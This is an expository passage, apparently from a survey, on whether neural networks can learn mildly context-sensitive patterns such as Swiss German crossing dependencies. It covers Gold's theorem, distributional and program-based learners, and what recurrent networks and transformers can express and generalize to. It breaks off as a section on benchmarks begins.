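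In *Why movement comes for free once you have adjunction*, Graf applies the idea to the trees of minimalist grammars, which build sentences by merging expressions and moving phrases. He argues that merge is already tier-based strictly local if the grammar allows recursive adjunction, the free addition of modifiers. Any number of modifiers can come between a verb and the noun it selects, so checking whether the two fit requires ignoring the modifiers. Movement needs the same kind of check, which ignores everything except moving phrases and their landing sites and tests whether each phrase is right below the site it moves to. A mind that can handle merge and modifiers would therefore need no extra computational resources for movement.

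On this view, syntax and phonology may be equally complex, with syntax working on trees and phonology on strings. Swiss German is still not context-free, because the crossing dependencies reappear when the grammar turns a tree into a string of words. A listener hears only the words and has to recover the tree. Graf's result is better read as a claim about the rules speakers know than as a lower estimate of the computational power needed to recognize strings.

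*Multilinear Grammar* limits grammar to a finite working memory and assigns hierarchy and cross-reference to meaning and context. It notes that someone at a lecture on an unfamiliar subject can recognize the grammar while missing almost all the content. This account works fairly well for the Dutch crossing clauses, where a listener could pair nouns and verbs by meaning, but less well for Swiss German, where the cases have to match too. A finite-memory grammar can enforce the right cases only up to a fixed depth, and the number of states it needs grows exponentially with that depth, as it does for nested brackets.

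## What a language's class implies for a learner

Researchers often train neural networks on artificial strings such as ww and treat the results as evidence about human language. This step from a language's class to a benchmark depends on four premises:

1. Human languages contain patterns whose idealization is mildly context-sensitive.
2. People acquire the general rule behind such a pattern from finite data.
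3. A model that captures human language must acquire the same rule.
4. Training a model on an abstract language with that pattern tests whether the model can acquire the rule.

If all four are true, a network that can't learn to match crossing dependencies is missing something that Swiss German speakers know.

The first premise requires only that a human language lie outside a given class, which can be proved without a full grammar of the language. Shieber needed only four claims about one kind of Swiss German clause, though the premise also depends on his assumption that the number of verbs in such a clause has no limit. Proving that a language lies inside a class does take an adequate grammar. Clark and Yoshinaka (2013), in *Distributional learning of parallel multiple context-free grammars*, point out that no one has written one for any human language in any formalism, so nobody knows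 which class any human language belongs to.

### Gold's theorem

A mathematical result from 1967 challenges the premise that people acquire a general rule from finite data. E. Mark Gold proved that, under certain conditions, no learner can master any of the classes in the Chomsky hierarchy. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives the definitions and a short proof.

Gold's learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from one language. Every sentence of the language appears at least once, in any order and any number of times, and nobody tells the learner which strings are ungrammatical. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the language if it eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess after that. It identifies a class if it identifies every language in the class from every such sequence.

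Let L₁ contain only the string a, let L₂ contain a and aa, let L₃ contain a, aa and aaa, and so on. Let L∞ contain all non-empty strings of a's. Suppose that some learner could identify all these languages. An adversary can then construct a sequence that defeats it:

1. Present a again and again until the learner guesses L₁. This must happen eventually, because otherwise the learner would fail on L₁.
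2. Present a and aa in turn until the learner guesses L₂.
3. Do the same for L₃, L₄ and every later language.

The whole sequence contains every string of a's, so it is a valid sequence for L∞. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, so it never identifies L∞, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof works for any class that contains an infinite chain of ever larger languages and their union. The regular languages are such a class, and so is every class that includes them.

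The theorem applies only to classes of languages, not to individual languages. Johnson criticizes writers who took it to show that relative clauses could make a language unlearnable. A learner that always guesses English identifies English immediately, however complex English is. The theorem also covers every possible method of turning data into guesses, whatever the learner's biases or memory. It therefore applies equally to children and transformers, and it can't show that people have an ability that networks lack. It also doesn't separate the levels of the hierarchy, since even the regular languages are too large a class for a learner to identify.

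Many cognitive scientists have concluded from Gold's theorem that children must be born with knowledge that narrows down the possible languages. Johnson replies that children learn differently from the learner in the theorem. Gold's learner must identify the language exactly from any sequence of examples, but has no time limit. Children hear ordinary speech and within a few years acquire something close to the language of the adults around them.

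A time limit shows how different a child's task is from that of Gold's learner. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after hearing about 4.28 million sentences. In Gold's setting, no learner could be guaranteed to identify the language within that many sentences, even with only two candidate languages, if the two had a sentence in common. The adversary could repeat that sentence 4.28 million times. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a result that causes no trouble for the calculators people use.

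Explicit corrections would also remove Gold's obstacle. Whether children get useful corrections is disputed, and *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites research on both sides. Networks trained as recognizers do get them, because about half their training strings carry the label "not in the language". Butoi and colleagues compare this labelling to the "informant" in Gold's theory. So a network's success with such data is weak evidence that it could learn the same rule from speech alone.

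*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports that Peng and colleagues proved that learners can identify languages across the Chomsky hierarchy if they see each string together with the steps a machine takes to accept it.

### Learning from random sentences

A common reply to Gold assumes that sentences are drawn at random from a fixed distribution rather than chosen by an adversary. The absence of a sentence is then itself evidence. Suppose one candidate language has 10 equally likely sentences, and another has the same 10 plus 90 more, with all 100 equally likely. Each of the shared sentences is ten times as probable under the smaller language, so after five of them, the data are 100,000 times as probable under the smaller language as under the larger one.

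A learner in Gold's setting may also reason this way, but the adversary can mislead it by withholding the other 90 sentences for as long as necessary. Random sampling makes such sequences extremely unlikely.

### Learning from contexts

Distributional learning groups strings into categories by the contexts they occur in. The idea goes back to linguists such as Zellig Harris. A context is a sentence with a gap, such as "the ___ slept". Both "dog" and "dog that bit the cat" fit this gap, which suggests they belong to the same category.

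Clark and Yoshinaka, in *Distributional Learning of Context-Free and Multiple Context-Free Grammars*, review how to extend the method to crossing dependencies. The learner uses sentences with two gaps and fills them with pairs of strings. One of their examples is a fragment of Swiss German that amounts to aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ with m and n at least 1. The table shows which pairs fit which contexts:

| Pair | a _ b c _ d | _ a b _ c d | a b _ c d _ |
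|---|---|---|---|
| (a, c) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (b, d) | Yes | No | Yes |
| (ab, cd) | Yes | No | No |
| (bb, dd) | Yes | No | Yes |

A learner that has tried only the first two contexts will treat (b, d) and (ab, cd) as interchangeable and produce wrong strings such as ababcdcd. The third context corrects this mistake. But (b, d) and (bb, dd) fit all the same contexts, so the learner keeps the rule that either can replace the other. Applying this rule repeatedly produces any number of crossing dependencies, so a finite table can generate an infinite language.

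To fill in the table, the learner has to ask a teacher whether particular strings are in the language. In the version that covers this fragment, the learner can also propose a whole grammar and receive a counterexample if the grammar is wrong, but children have no teacher who answers either kind of query.

Without a teacher, and with Gold's arbitrary sequences, the method must make the strong assumption that strings sharing one context share all their contexts. Even aⁿbⁿ violates this, because a and aab can both come before b, but only a can come before abb. When the assumption is applied to pairs of strings, Clark and Yoshinaka call it "far too strong" to be useful, since it excludes even a language whose only string is aaabaaa.

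In *Strong learning of some Probabilistic Multiple Context-Free Grammars*, Clark (2021) presents an algorithm that learns from random samples instead of a teacher. With enough positive examples, it converges to a grammar with the same structure as the original, not just one that generates the same strings. It can learn a language with crossing dependencies modelled on Swiss German, so crossing dependencies do not in themselves prevent learning from positive examples. But the algorithm requires each category to have certain words that no other category uses, and Clark acknowledges that the grammars it learns are too limited to describe human languages.

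Small transformers can also build categories from contexts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, invented a language in which one group of words occurred only with the pattern BAA and another only with ABA. Counting single words couldn't separate the two groups, because both patterns contain two A's and one B. The network learned to separate them, but a control network trained on data in which both groups occurred with ABA did not. The patterns are three symbols long, so the experiment doesn't test unlimited dependencies.

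### Learning by writing programs

Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, tested a learner that searches for a computer program that would produce the strings it has been given, without using grammars or neural networks. It scores programs higher if they are shorter and make those strings more probable. The programs combine simple operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first symbol of a string, inserting one string into the middle of another, flipping a coin, and calling the program again.

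Yang and Piantadosi gave their learning model positive examples from 56 simple formal languages. It usually needed few examples, often under ten. It learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ almost perfectly from about 10 strings, while a learner that only memorized its examples needed about 100,000 to reach a similar score. It also learned aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, the pattern from the Swiss German proof, and needed a few hundred strings to learn a simplified English grammar. Its searches took between a minute and a week.

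The experiment also suggests why finite data could lead a learner to an infinite language. The program learned the language of all strings of a's more easily than the language containing only a, aa and aaa, because "keep adding a's" is a shorter rule than one that stops at three. If people also prefer short descriptions, they could acquire an unlimited rule without hearing a very long sentence. That would support the second premise, but Yang and Piantadosi don't claim that people search for rules the way the program does.

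The learner had difficulty with MIX, the language with completely free word order, and learned the Chinese number names and a^(2ⁿ) only approximately. Its success also depends on which operations are chosen. For example, inserting one string into the middle of another makes long-distance dependencies easy to describe.

Murphy and Leivada objected that the model learns "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang (2022), in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada*, answer that the programs it learns are structured. The program for aⁿbⁿ puts an a at the start and a b at the end, and sometimes calls itself to fill the middle, so its calls form the same nested tree as a grammar would. This is a good answer to the claim that the model learns no structure, but the scores depend only on strings, so a program that built them differently from the way people do could score just as well.

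### Whether a model needs the same rule

Even if people acquire an unlimited rule, a model might not need it. People rarely nest or cross more than three clauses, so a model with a rule limited to that depth could match nearly everything they say and write.

Producing correct sentences is also easier than identifying a language. In 2024, Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed Gold's task so that the learner only has to produce new sentences and, after some point, make no more errors. A learner can do this for any countable collection of infinite languages, which includes the infinite languages of every class in the Chomsky hierarchy. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) explains that the learner only has to stay within some infinite "safe" part of the language. For instance, it could keep producing sentences like "the dog chased the cat that bit the mouse that died" forever and never put one clause in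 the middle of another. Fluent output is therefore not enough to show that a model has acquired the general rule.

This result doesn't give the number of examples the learner needs. *Language Generation* (2025) proves that for finite collections of context-free languages, no computable formula gives a sufficient number.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what it means to capture human language. A model can produce acceptable text without the rule, but a theory of what speakers know needs it, because speakers distinguish correct sentences from likely ones. Ziv and colleagues contrast the mouse sentence, which is correct but unlikely, with "the keys to the cabinet is on the table", a mistake that people often make. They argue that it is unclear whether language models, which output probabilities, represent correctness separately. A depth-limited rule would treat very deep sentences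 as mistakes too. The premise is therefore plausible for models proposed as theories of human language, but not for language models in general.

### Why a class is not a ranking of difficulty

The fourth premise is that an abstract language with the right pattern can be used to test for the rule. People often confuse this premise with a weaker argument, that a learner of human language must be able to learn every language up to the mildly context-sensitive level.

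A language's class determines what kind of memory a recognizer needs to be correct at every length. A network that works like a finite-state automaton can't implement the full rule for ww, however well it does on short strings. But the class doesn't indicate how hard the rule is to find, since each class includes trivial languages from the classes below it, as well as many languages unlike any human one.

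Parity, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s, is a regular language, but no known human syntax depends on whether a count is odd or even. If English syntax did, a sentence might be grammatical only if it contained an odd number of plural nouns, so adding "and dogs" anywhere would make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. Transformers struggle with Parity because of the way attention combines information, but that difficulty is not evidence that they would struggle with human syntax.

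Which languages are difficult also depends on the learner. Yang and Piantadosi's program learner had trouble with MIX, which lies outside the tree-adjoining languages. Yet Clark and Yoshinaka call MIX "quite a simple language" to learn from contexts, because two strings are interchangeable whenever they have the same surplus of one letter over another. None of the distributional methods in their chapter can learn the language of a's followed by a different number of b's, even though it is context-free. The program learner did better on aⁿbⁿcⁿ than the language's class would suggest, and worse on some finite-state languages that take a long program to describe. Yang and Piantadosi conclude that the length of a language's shortest description may predict difficulty better than its level in the hierarchy.

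It is best to choose test languages for their pattern rather than their class. A test on ww or aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ requires the kind of matching found in Swiss German. It also removes meaning, familiar words and other clues, so success is harder to explain by shortcuts. But those clues might help a learner find the rule, so failure on the bare strings doesn't prove that the learner would fail on Swiss German.

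### Four senses of "can learn"

When researchers say that a network "can learn" a language, they may mean any of four things:

1. **Expressible:** some setting of the weights gives the right answer for every string.
2. **Reachable:** training finds such a setting.
3. **Correct at familiar lengths:** the trained network handles new strings no longer than those in training.
4. **Correct at greater lengths:** the trained network also handles longer strings.

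A proof that a network can express the rule for copied strings ww doesn't show that it will learn the rule from training strings in which w has at most 20 symbols. Butoi and colleagues note that the training algorithm may make the set of languages a network learns in practice much smaller than the set it can express. If training fails, suitable weights may still exist.

If a network succeeds on new strings in which w has at most 20 symbols, it has done more than memorize its examples, but it could still have learned a rule with a built-in length limit. Success on strings in which w has 100 symbols is much better evidence that it learned the general rule, though no finite test can establish that a network is correct at every length.

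The evidence from humans is strongest for correctness at familiar lengths. Shieber's speakers accepted and rejected clauses he had made up, and Bambara speakers can use the "whichever" construction with unfamiliar compounds such as "black rice searcher". Children reach this level of ability from ordinary experience, with far less language than large language models get. Ziv and colleagues assume that a child hears about 30,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need about 730 years to hear the training text of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and more than 800,000 years to hear that of a small Llama 3.2 model. A network that needs this much text may learn the rule, but not from the amount of data a child gets.

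The evidence that people are correct at greater lengths is much weaker, because the claim that they know an unlimited rule depends on attributing their trouble with deeply nested sentences to limited memory. The claim that a human brain can express the unlimited rule also depends on ignoring memory limits, since a brain's memory is finite. A network that fails on strings five times as long as its training strings therefore differs from the rule that linguists attribute to speakers, but not necessarily from how speakers behave.

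## What neural architectures can recognize in principle

A network can learn a rule only if some setting of its weights can express it. For some architectures, the range of expressible rules depends heavily on how precisely the network stores numbers and how many steps it may take.

### Why Turing completeness settles little

In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine and so can recognize every recursively enumerable language. Their network stores a whole stack of 0s and 1s in a single number between 0 and 1. Written in base 4, the number has a digit 1 for each 0 on the stack and a digit 3 for each 1, starting with the top of the stack. A stack with 1 on top of 0 is 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To push a symbol, the network divides the number by 4 and adds 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. To pop one, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts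 the whole-number part. Two such stacks can serve as a tape, one for each side of the machine's head.

The proof makes two assumptions that real networks don't meet. The first is that a number can have as many digits as the stack requires. Each stack symbol takes up two binary digits, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for about 12 symbols. The second is that the network can keep computing after it has read the string, for as long as the simulated machine runs.

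Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved a similar theorem for transformers in 2019, again with unlimited precision. Their transformer writes out symbols one at a time and reads each one back, so its output can record every step of a Turing machine. Researchers now call such intermediate output a chain of thought. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can recognize only context-sensitive languages if the length of its chain of thought is proportional to the length of the input. They also showed that a chain of polynomial length lets it solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

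Most of the results below concern a network that reads a string once, with numbers of limited precision, and then answers immediately.

### Recurrent networks as automata

A simple recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite-state automaton, because its hidden vector can take only finitely many values. The same is true of an LSTM and every other network with a fixed-size memory, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. In 2019, Merrill compared what architectures compute when their weights grow so large that every squashing function outputs one of its extreme values. Each hidden unit of a simple recurrent network is then −1 or 1, so d units give at most 2ᵈ states, and the network is still a finite-state automaton. But an LSTM's memory cell is not squashed and can keep running totals, so an LSTM is a finite-state automaton with counters.

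Two counters are enough to recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The first goes up at every a and down at every b, and the second goes up at every b and down at every c. The automaton uses its ordinary states to check the order of the letters, and it accepts the string if the order is right and both counters end at zero. A counter needs far less precision than a stack stored in a number, because counting to n takes only about log₂ n binary digits. A 32-bit floating-point number can count exactly to more than 16 million.

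Counters can't store the order of symbols in a long string. After reading 100 symbols, a device with four counters that change by at most 1 per symbol has at most 201⁴, or about 1.6 billion, counter settings. There are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100 made of a's and b's, and the device would have to distinguish all of them to recognize ww. The number of settings grows polynomially with length while the number of strings grows exponentially, so no fixed number of counters or states is enough. For the same reason, such devices can't recognize mirror-image strings or Dyck languages with two types of bracket.

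Two counters are enough to recognize aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, the language at the end of Shieber's Swiss German proof. One compares the a's with the c's, and the other compares the b's with the d's. Shieber got this simple language by selecting clauses in which all the accusative nouns of one kind come before all the dative ones. In clauses where the two cases alternate freely, a recognizer has to keep track of their order, as it does for ww. A network could therefore recognize the language used in the proof without the memory that the full construction requires.

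### Circuit classes and transformers

A transformer has no running state, so automata are a poor model of it, and theorists compare it with Boolean circuits instead. A Boolean circuit passes its input bits through layers of gates to a single output bit, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so a language needs a family of circuits, one for every length n. In the classes below, the number of gates may grow only polynomially with n.

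| Class | Gates | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Fixed | ww |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus threshold gates | Fixed | Parity |
| NC¹ | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Every regular language |
| AC¹ | As for AC⁰ | Proportional to log n | Every context-free language |
| TC¹ | As for TC⁰ | Proportional to log n | Everything in the rows above |

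A threshold gate tests whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. Each class in the table includes the ones above it. The copy language is in the lowest class because the circuit for strings of length 2n can compare symbol 1 with symbol n + 1, symbol 2 with symbol n + 2 and so on, all at once. Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, and checking for a copy needs very few.

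Transformers with a fixed number of layers fall within TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows no faster than log n, where n is the input length. Each layer mostly computes weighted sums, and a threshold circuit of fixed depth can add n numbers. The circuit for the whole transformer therefore has fixed depth too.

TC⁰ probably leaves out some regular languages. One example involves five cups in a row and strings in which each symbol specifies two cups to swap. A string is in the language if the cups end up in their original order. There are 120 possible orders, so a finite automaton with 120 states can recognize the language, and so can a simple recurrent network. But the problem is complete for NC¹, so if TC⁰ circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC¹. Most theorists believe they can't, though nobody has proved it. With four cups, fixed-depth circuits can solve the problem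 because the swaps have a simpler algebraic structure.

Numerical precision and padding determine which languages in TC⁰ a transformer can recognize. Padding adds blank symbols to the end of the input, giving the network more positions to compute in. One layer of ordinary attention makes about n² comparisons over n positions, but some circuits in TC⁰ need n³ gates or more. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding symbols recognize exactly the languages in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) finds that this result depends on precision but hardly depends on the type of attention or the size of the vectors. If precision stays fixed as the string gets longer, the network can't count without limit and recognizes only languages in AC⁰.

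### Counting with attention, and the problem of Parity

A transformer counts by averaging. Suppose an attention head gives every position the same weight, and that the value is 1 for an a, −1 for a b and 0 for a c. The head then computes

(number of a's − number of b's) / n

One attention head can compare the number of a's with the number of b's by computing a value that is zero exactly when they are equal. A second head can compare b's with c's in the same way. To recognize aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the network must also check the order. Other heads can look for an a with a b or c before it, or a b with a c before it, and the next layer can check that no position has such an error.

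Without the check on order, the same two heads recognize MIX, the language of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in any order. A transformer needs only one layer of counting to recognize MIX, although mathematicians took 26 years to prove that it is a multiple context-free language.

Averaging also explains why Parity is hard. Changing any one symbol from 0 to 1 or back changes the answer, but in a string of 1,000 symbols it moves an average by only 1/1,000. Michael Hahn used this fact in 2020 to prove that, under certain assumptions about the network, a transformer's predictions on Parity must approach chance as the strings get longer. He also proved that transformers with hard attention, in which each head attends to a single position, can't recognize Parity or the Dyck language with two types of bracket.

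Later work narrowed both results. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer that recognizes Parity at every length. It counts the 1s, uses its position vectors to test whether the count is odd, and magnifies the tiny differences with layer normalization, which rescales each vector. But Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when a function is this sensitive to single symbols, small changes to the weights ruin the solution, which makes it hard to find by training. Hard attention also turned out to be more limited than Hahn had shown. According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026), some hard-attention transformers can recognize only those regular languages whose automata never return to a state after leaving it.

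### Brackets of limited and unlimited depth

The Dyck language with k types of bracket and at most m open at once is regular, but its automaton needs more than kᵐ states. In 2020, John Hewitt and colleagues proved that a recurrent network can handle this language using a number of hidden units proportional to m log k, and that no network can do it with substantially fewer. The network divides its hidden vector into m slots and stores the type of one open bracket in each. With 100 types of bracket and a depth of 5, each slot needs 7 binary digits, so 35 digits are enough to distinguish about ten billion possible sequences of open brackets. The network uses a small multiple of 35 hidden units to push and pop brackets.

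This weakens the argument that a device with finite memory must learn a separate fact about agreement at every depth. The slots are still separate parts of the network, but the weights that compare an opening bracket with a closing one can always act on the top slot, so the network can apply one matching rule at every depth up to m.

In 2021, Shunyu Yao and colleagues gave two transformer constructions for processing brackets nested at most m levels deep. The first uses hard attention and m + 1 layers. In each layer, every bracket attends to its nearest unmatched neighbour, and matching pairs drop out, so m layers are enough to remove m levels of nesting. The second needs only two layers. Its first layer subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones to find the depth at each position, and its second attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.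 In `({}`, for example, the curly brackets have already matched, so the network finds the round bracket at depth 1 and can predict that a round closing bracket may come next.

In the second construction, the network computes nesting depth by counting instead of storing each open bracket, which suggests that unlimited nesting is possible too. Fixed-depth transformers can in fact recognize Dyck languages with any number of bracket types and no limit on nesting depth if their precision grows with log n.

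### Networks with stacks and tapes

Another way to give a network unlimited memory is to attach an external memory, such as a stack. The usual training method calculates how a small change in the weights would change the result, so it doesn't work with an ordinary stack, where the network either pushes or doesn't. A differentiable stack uses a mixture of pushing and not pushing instead.

In one common design, from 2015, the network gives weights to three actions at each step: push, pop and do nothing. The new stack is the weighted average, cell by cell, of the three stacks these actions would produce. If the weights are 0.9 for push and 0.1 for doing nothing, the new symbol makes up 90% of the top cell and the old top makes up the rest. If the weights are always exactly 0 or 1, the network has an ordinary stack. Otherwise errors build up, and after 20 steps that each give the right action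 a weight of 0.9, the correct stack makes up only about 12% of the mixture.

A tape works the same way, except that the actions move a head left or right and let the network write at any cell. To recognize two copies of a string with a marker between them, the network can write the first copy, return to its start and compare it with the second copy symbol by symbol. In both designs, longer strings use more memory cells, so the network doesn't have to store more digits in the same number.

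A stack of this kind follows a single sequence of actions, which is not enough to recognize every context-free language. For example, to recognize mirror-image strings with no marker in the middle, a pushdown automaton has to guess where the middle is. In 2020, Brian DuSell and David Chiang introduced a nondeterministic stack that tracks all the guesses at once. Runs of the automaton that share a stretch of stack also share the computation for it, so the time grows with the cube of the string's length rather than exponentially. At each step, the network receives, for each possible symbol, the total weight of the runs with that symbol on top of the stack.

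In 2023, DuSell and Chiang proved that this network can recognize some languages that are not context-free. An ordinary pushdown automaton accepts if at least one of its runs succeeds. The network's decision depends on the weights of all the runs together, so it can use some runs to check one context-free condition and others to check a second, and accept only if both groups succeed. This lets it recognize the intersection of any finite number of context-free languages. The language aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ is such an intersection, since one condition can require equal numbers of a's and c's, and the other equal numbers of b's and d's.

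### Repeating layers to recognize every context-free language

A transformer can also gain power by repeating the same layers more times for longer strings. To simulate a finite automaton on a string of n symbols, about log n repetitions are enough. Each symbol acts as a function from old states to new states. The network combines the functions of neighbouring symbols, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one function covers the whole string, which takes 10 rounds for 1,024 symbols. Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers*, extended this method to automata that read trees, provided the trees are balanced.

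Parse trees are often unbalanced. A sentence of length n with many nested clauses has a tree almost n levels deep, so working upwards one level at a time would take about n steps. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer can recognize every context-free language by repeating its layers only about log n times, if it also has about n⁶ padding symbols.

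Their method relies on Camille Jordan's 1869 result that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces no larger than half the tree. Cutting a parse tree at that node gives smaller pieces, which the network can then cut in the same way, all at once. For a string of 100 symbols, the process takes about 16 steps plus a fixed number, however lopsided the tree is.

Some pieces have a hole. Cutting the innermost clauses out of "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" leaves "the mouse … died", which is a correct sentence if a suitable clause fills the gap. There are about N² pieces without a hole, since each is defined by its two ends. A hole adds two more ends, which raises the count to about N⁴. The right cut isn't known in advance, so the network tries every cut of every piece at the same time. Each piece with a hole can be cut in about N² ways, so this takes about N⁴ × N² = N⁶ padding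 symbols. Pieces with holes have the same form as the pairs of strings in tree-adjoining grammars, but here they are used to parse a context-free language faster.

Restrictions on the grammar make recognition much cheaper:

| Languages | Repetitions | Padding symbols | Padding for 100 symbols, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All context-free | log N | N⁶ | 1 trillion |
| Unambiguous | (log N)² | N³ | 1 million |
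| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² | 10,000 |

These figures assume that some attention heads can attend to later positions. If every position can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models, the proofs need one more factor of N in each row.

A language is unambiguous if it has a grammar that gives every string at most one parse tree, as Dyck languages do. For such a language, the network can work upwards from single symbols. In each round, it marks every stretch of the string that it can build by adding already marked pieces to another marked piece. Because no string has two trees, at most one chain of steps connects any two stretches, so the network can follow each chain quickly. It needs about log N rounds of about log N repetitions each. If the grammar is also linear, a single round is enough, because each rule has at most one nonterminal on its right side, as in S → aSb.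 The language aⁿbⁿ and the language of mirror-image strings are both unambiguous and linear.

A human language might have an unambiguous grammar that generates the right strings, but that grammar would assign only one tree to "they are flying planes". The lower computational requirements therefore apply to deciding whether a sentence is grammatical, not to finding all its structures.

All these amounts of padding and repetition are sufficient, but nobody has shown that smaller amounts would fail. For one hard language, the true Boolean formulas written with each operator after its arguments, Jerad and colleagues found a method that uses log N repetitions and no padding. Fixed-depth transformers can't recognize this language unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. In their training experiments, which used at most about N padding symbols, repeating layers improved accuracy on this language by 8 percentage points,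 the largest gain on any language they tested.

### Multiple context-free languages need no higher class

Jerad and colleagues cover only context-free languages, but older results on parsing extend the conclusion to Swiss German and beyond through a complexity class called LOGCFL. *Hypertree Decompositions and Tractable Queries* defines this class as the set of problems that a machine with only logarithmic working memory can translate into recognizing a context-free language. LOGCFL lies within AC¹, so circuits of depth log n can solve every problem in it.

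Kanazawa (2007) proved in *Parsing and Generation as Datalog Queries* that recognition for tree-adjoining and multiple context-free grammars is also in LOGCFL. Kanazawa credits the result for strings to 1986 work by Joost Engelfriet. The proof covers even parallel multiple context-free grammars, which can copy strings without limit and generate the language a^(2ⁿ). *Upper Bounds on Recognition of a Hierarchy of Non-Context-Free Languages* proves the same bound for every level of another hierarchy above the context-free languages.

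Svete and colleagues proved that transformers with polynomial padding and about log n repetitions recognize exactly the languages in TC¹ if precision grows with length, and exactly those in AC¹ if precision is fixed. Both classes contain LOGCFL, which includes every multiple context-free language, so polynomial padding and about log n repetitions are enough to recognize any of these languages. Up to a constant factor, these transformers need no more depth for mildly context-sensitive languages than for context-free ones. They may need more padding, because a category with more strings has more start and end positions to track.

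### C-RASP and longer strings

Expressivity is a poor guide to length generalization. Fixed-depth transformers can express both Parity and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, but trained ones usually handle longer strings only for the second. A small programming language called C-RASP predicts this difference much better. Its programs compute two kinds of value at each position of a string: truth values and counts. They can check which symbol is at a position, count the earlier positions where a condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". This program recognizes balanced brackets of one type:

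open(i) = number of opening brackets up to position i  
close(i) = number of closing brackets up to position i  
error(i) = close(i) > open(i)  
errors(i) = number of positions up to i where error holds  
accept if, at the last position, open = close and errors = 0

One version of the language also lets a program use limited information about positions, such as whether a position is even or what the previous symbol was.

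Huang, Yang and colleagues connected these programs to learning in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024). Their idealized learner fits a rule perfectly on all strings up to length n/2, using a transformer that is close to the simplest by a certain measure. If the rule has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all strings up to length n. Roughly, this works because a limit on complexity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and long enough training strings eliminate the wrong ones. The theorem doesn't specify how long the training strings must be, and real training only approximates such a learner.

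No C-RASP program recognizes parity or the copy language. Suppose two people want to run a C-RASP program on a string of length n, with one holding the first half and the other holding the second. Huang and colleagues proved that the first person needs to send only about log n bits, because the program uses the first half mainly through counts. But checking that the two halves of a binary string are identical requires sending about n/2 bits. Copying is possible if no symbol occurs twice in the original string, because the network can find the current symbol there and output the one after it.

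The lack of a program doesn't prove that a trained transformer must fail at any particular length. But Huang and colleagues found programs for 13 regular languages and proved that none exists for four others, and in their experiments transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four.

Yang and colleagues then found an exact test for which regular languages have a program. These are the languages that can be built up, by a kind of repeated composition, from Dyck languages with one type of bracket and limited depth. The test separates even similar languages. The language of strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa has a program, but the language made of ab and aabb does not. Think of each a as a step up and each b as a step down. In the first language, every block that goes below the starting level must go down exactly two steps, so it visits the first level down twice and the second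 once. A program can therefore check, by counting, that whenever the path returns to the start, the first level down has been visited exactly twice as often as the second. In the second language, a block may reach the second level up once or not at all. A wrong block that reaches it twice can be offset by a correct block that never does, so the totals can still look correct. On 125 regular languages, with training strings of up to 50 symbols and test strings of up to 500, the test predicted well which ones transformers would generalize on.

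A chain of thought extends what C-RASP can do, but less than the Turing completeness theorems suggest. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof et al., 2026) gives a program that solves Parity with a chain of thought. For the input 1101, the program writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more word than there are 1s, and then repeats the last word as its answer. Each step requires only counting and looking at the previous symbol.

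But Kraus and colleagues also proved that with a fixed alphabet, a chain of thought that follows a C-RASP program can solve only problems in TC⁰, so it can't solve the five-cups problem unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. The obstacle is finding the right place in a long record of earlier steps. They solve this by giving every memory cell its own label, with more labels for larger problems, and recording each change to a cell, so the network can work out the cell's current content by counting changes. With these labels, the idealized learner can generalize to simulations of any Turing machine. The transformers they trained on Parity without such labels failed on longer inputs, even with a chain of thought.

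The table applies both tests to six languages, for a transformer that answers without a chain of thought. The third column allows padding.

| Language | Chomsky class | Can a fixed-depth transformer express it? | C-RASP program? | Predicted difficulty on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Regular | Yes | No | High |
| Five cups return to their original order | Regular | Not unless TC⁰ equals NC¹ | No | Very high |
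| aⁿbⁿ | Context-free | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Dyck language with two types of bracket | Context-free | Yes | No | High |
| MIX | Context-sensitive (multiple context-free) | Yes | Yes | Low |
| ww | Context-sensitive (tree-adjoining) | Yes | No | High |

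## Benchmarks across the hierarchy and their results

Researchers find out which formal languages neural networks learn in practice by training them on samples from each language and testing them on new strings. The scores depend on both the networks and how the researchers chose the new strings.

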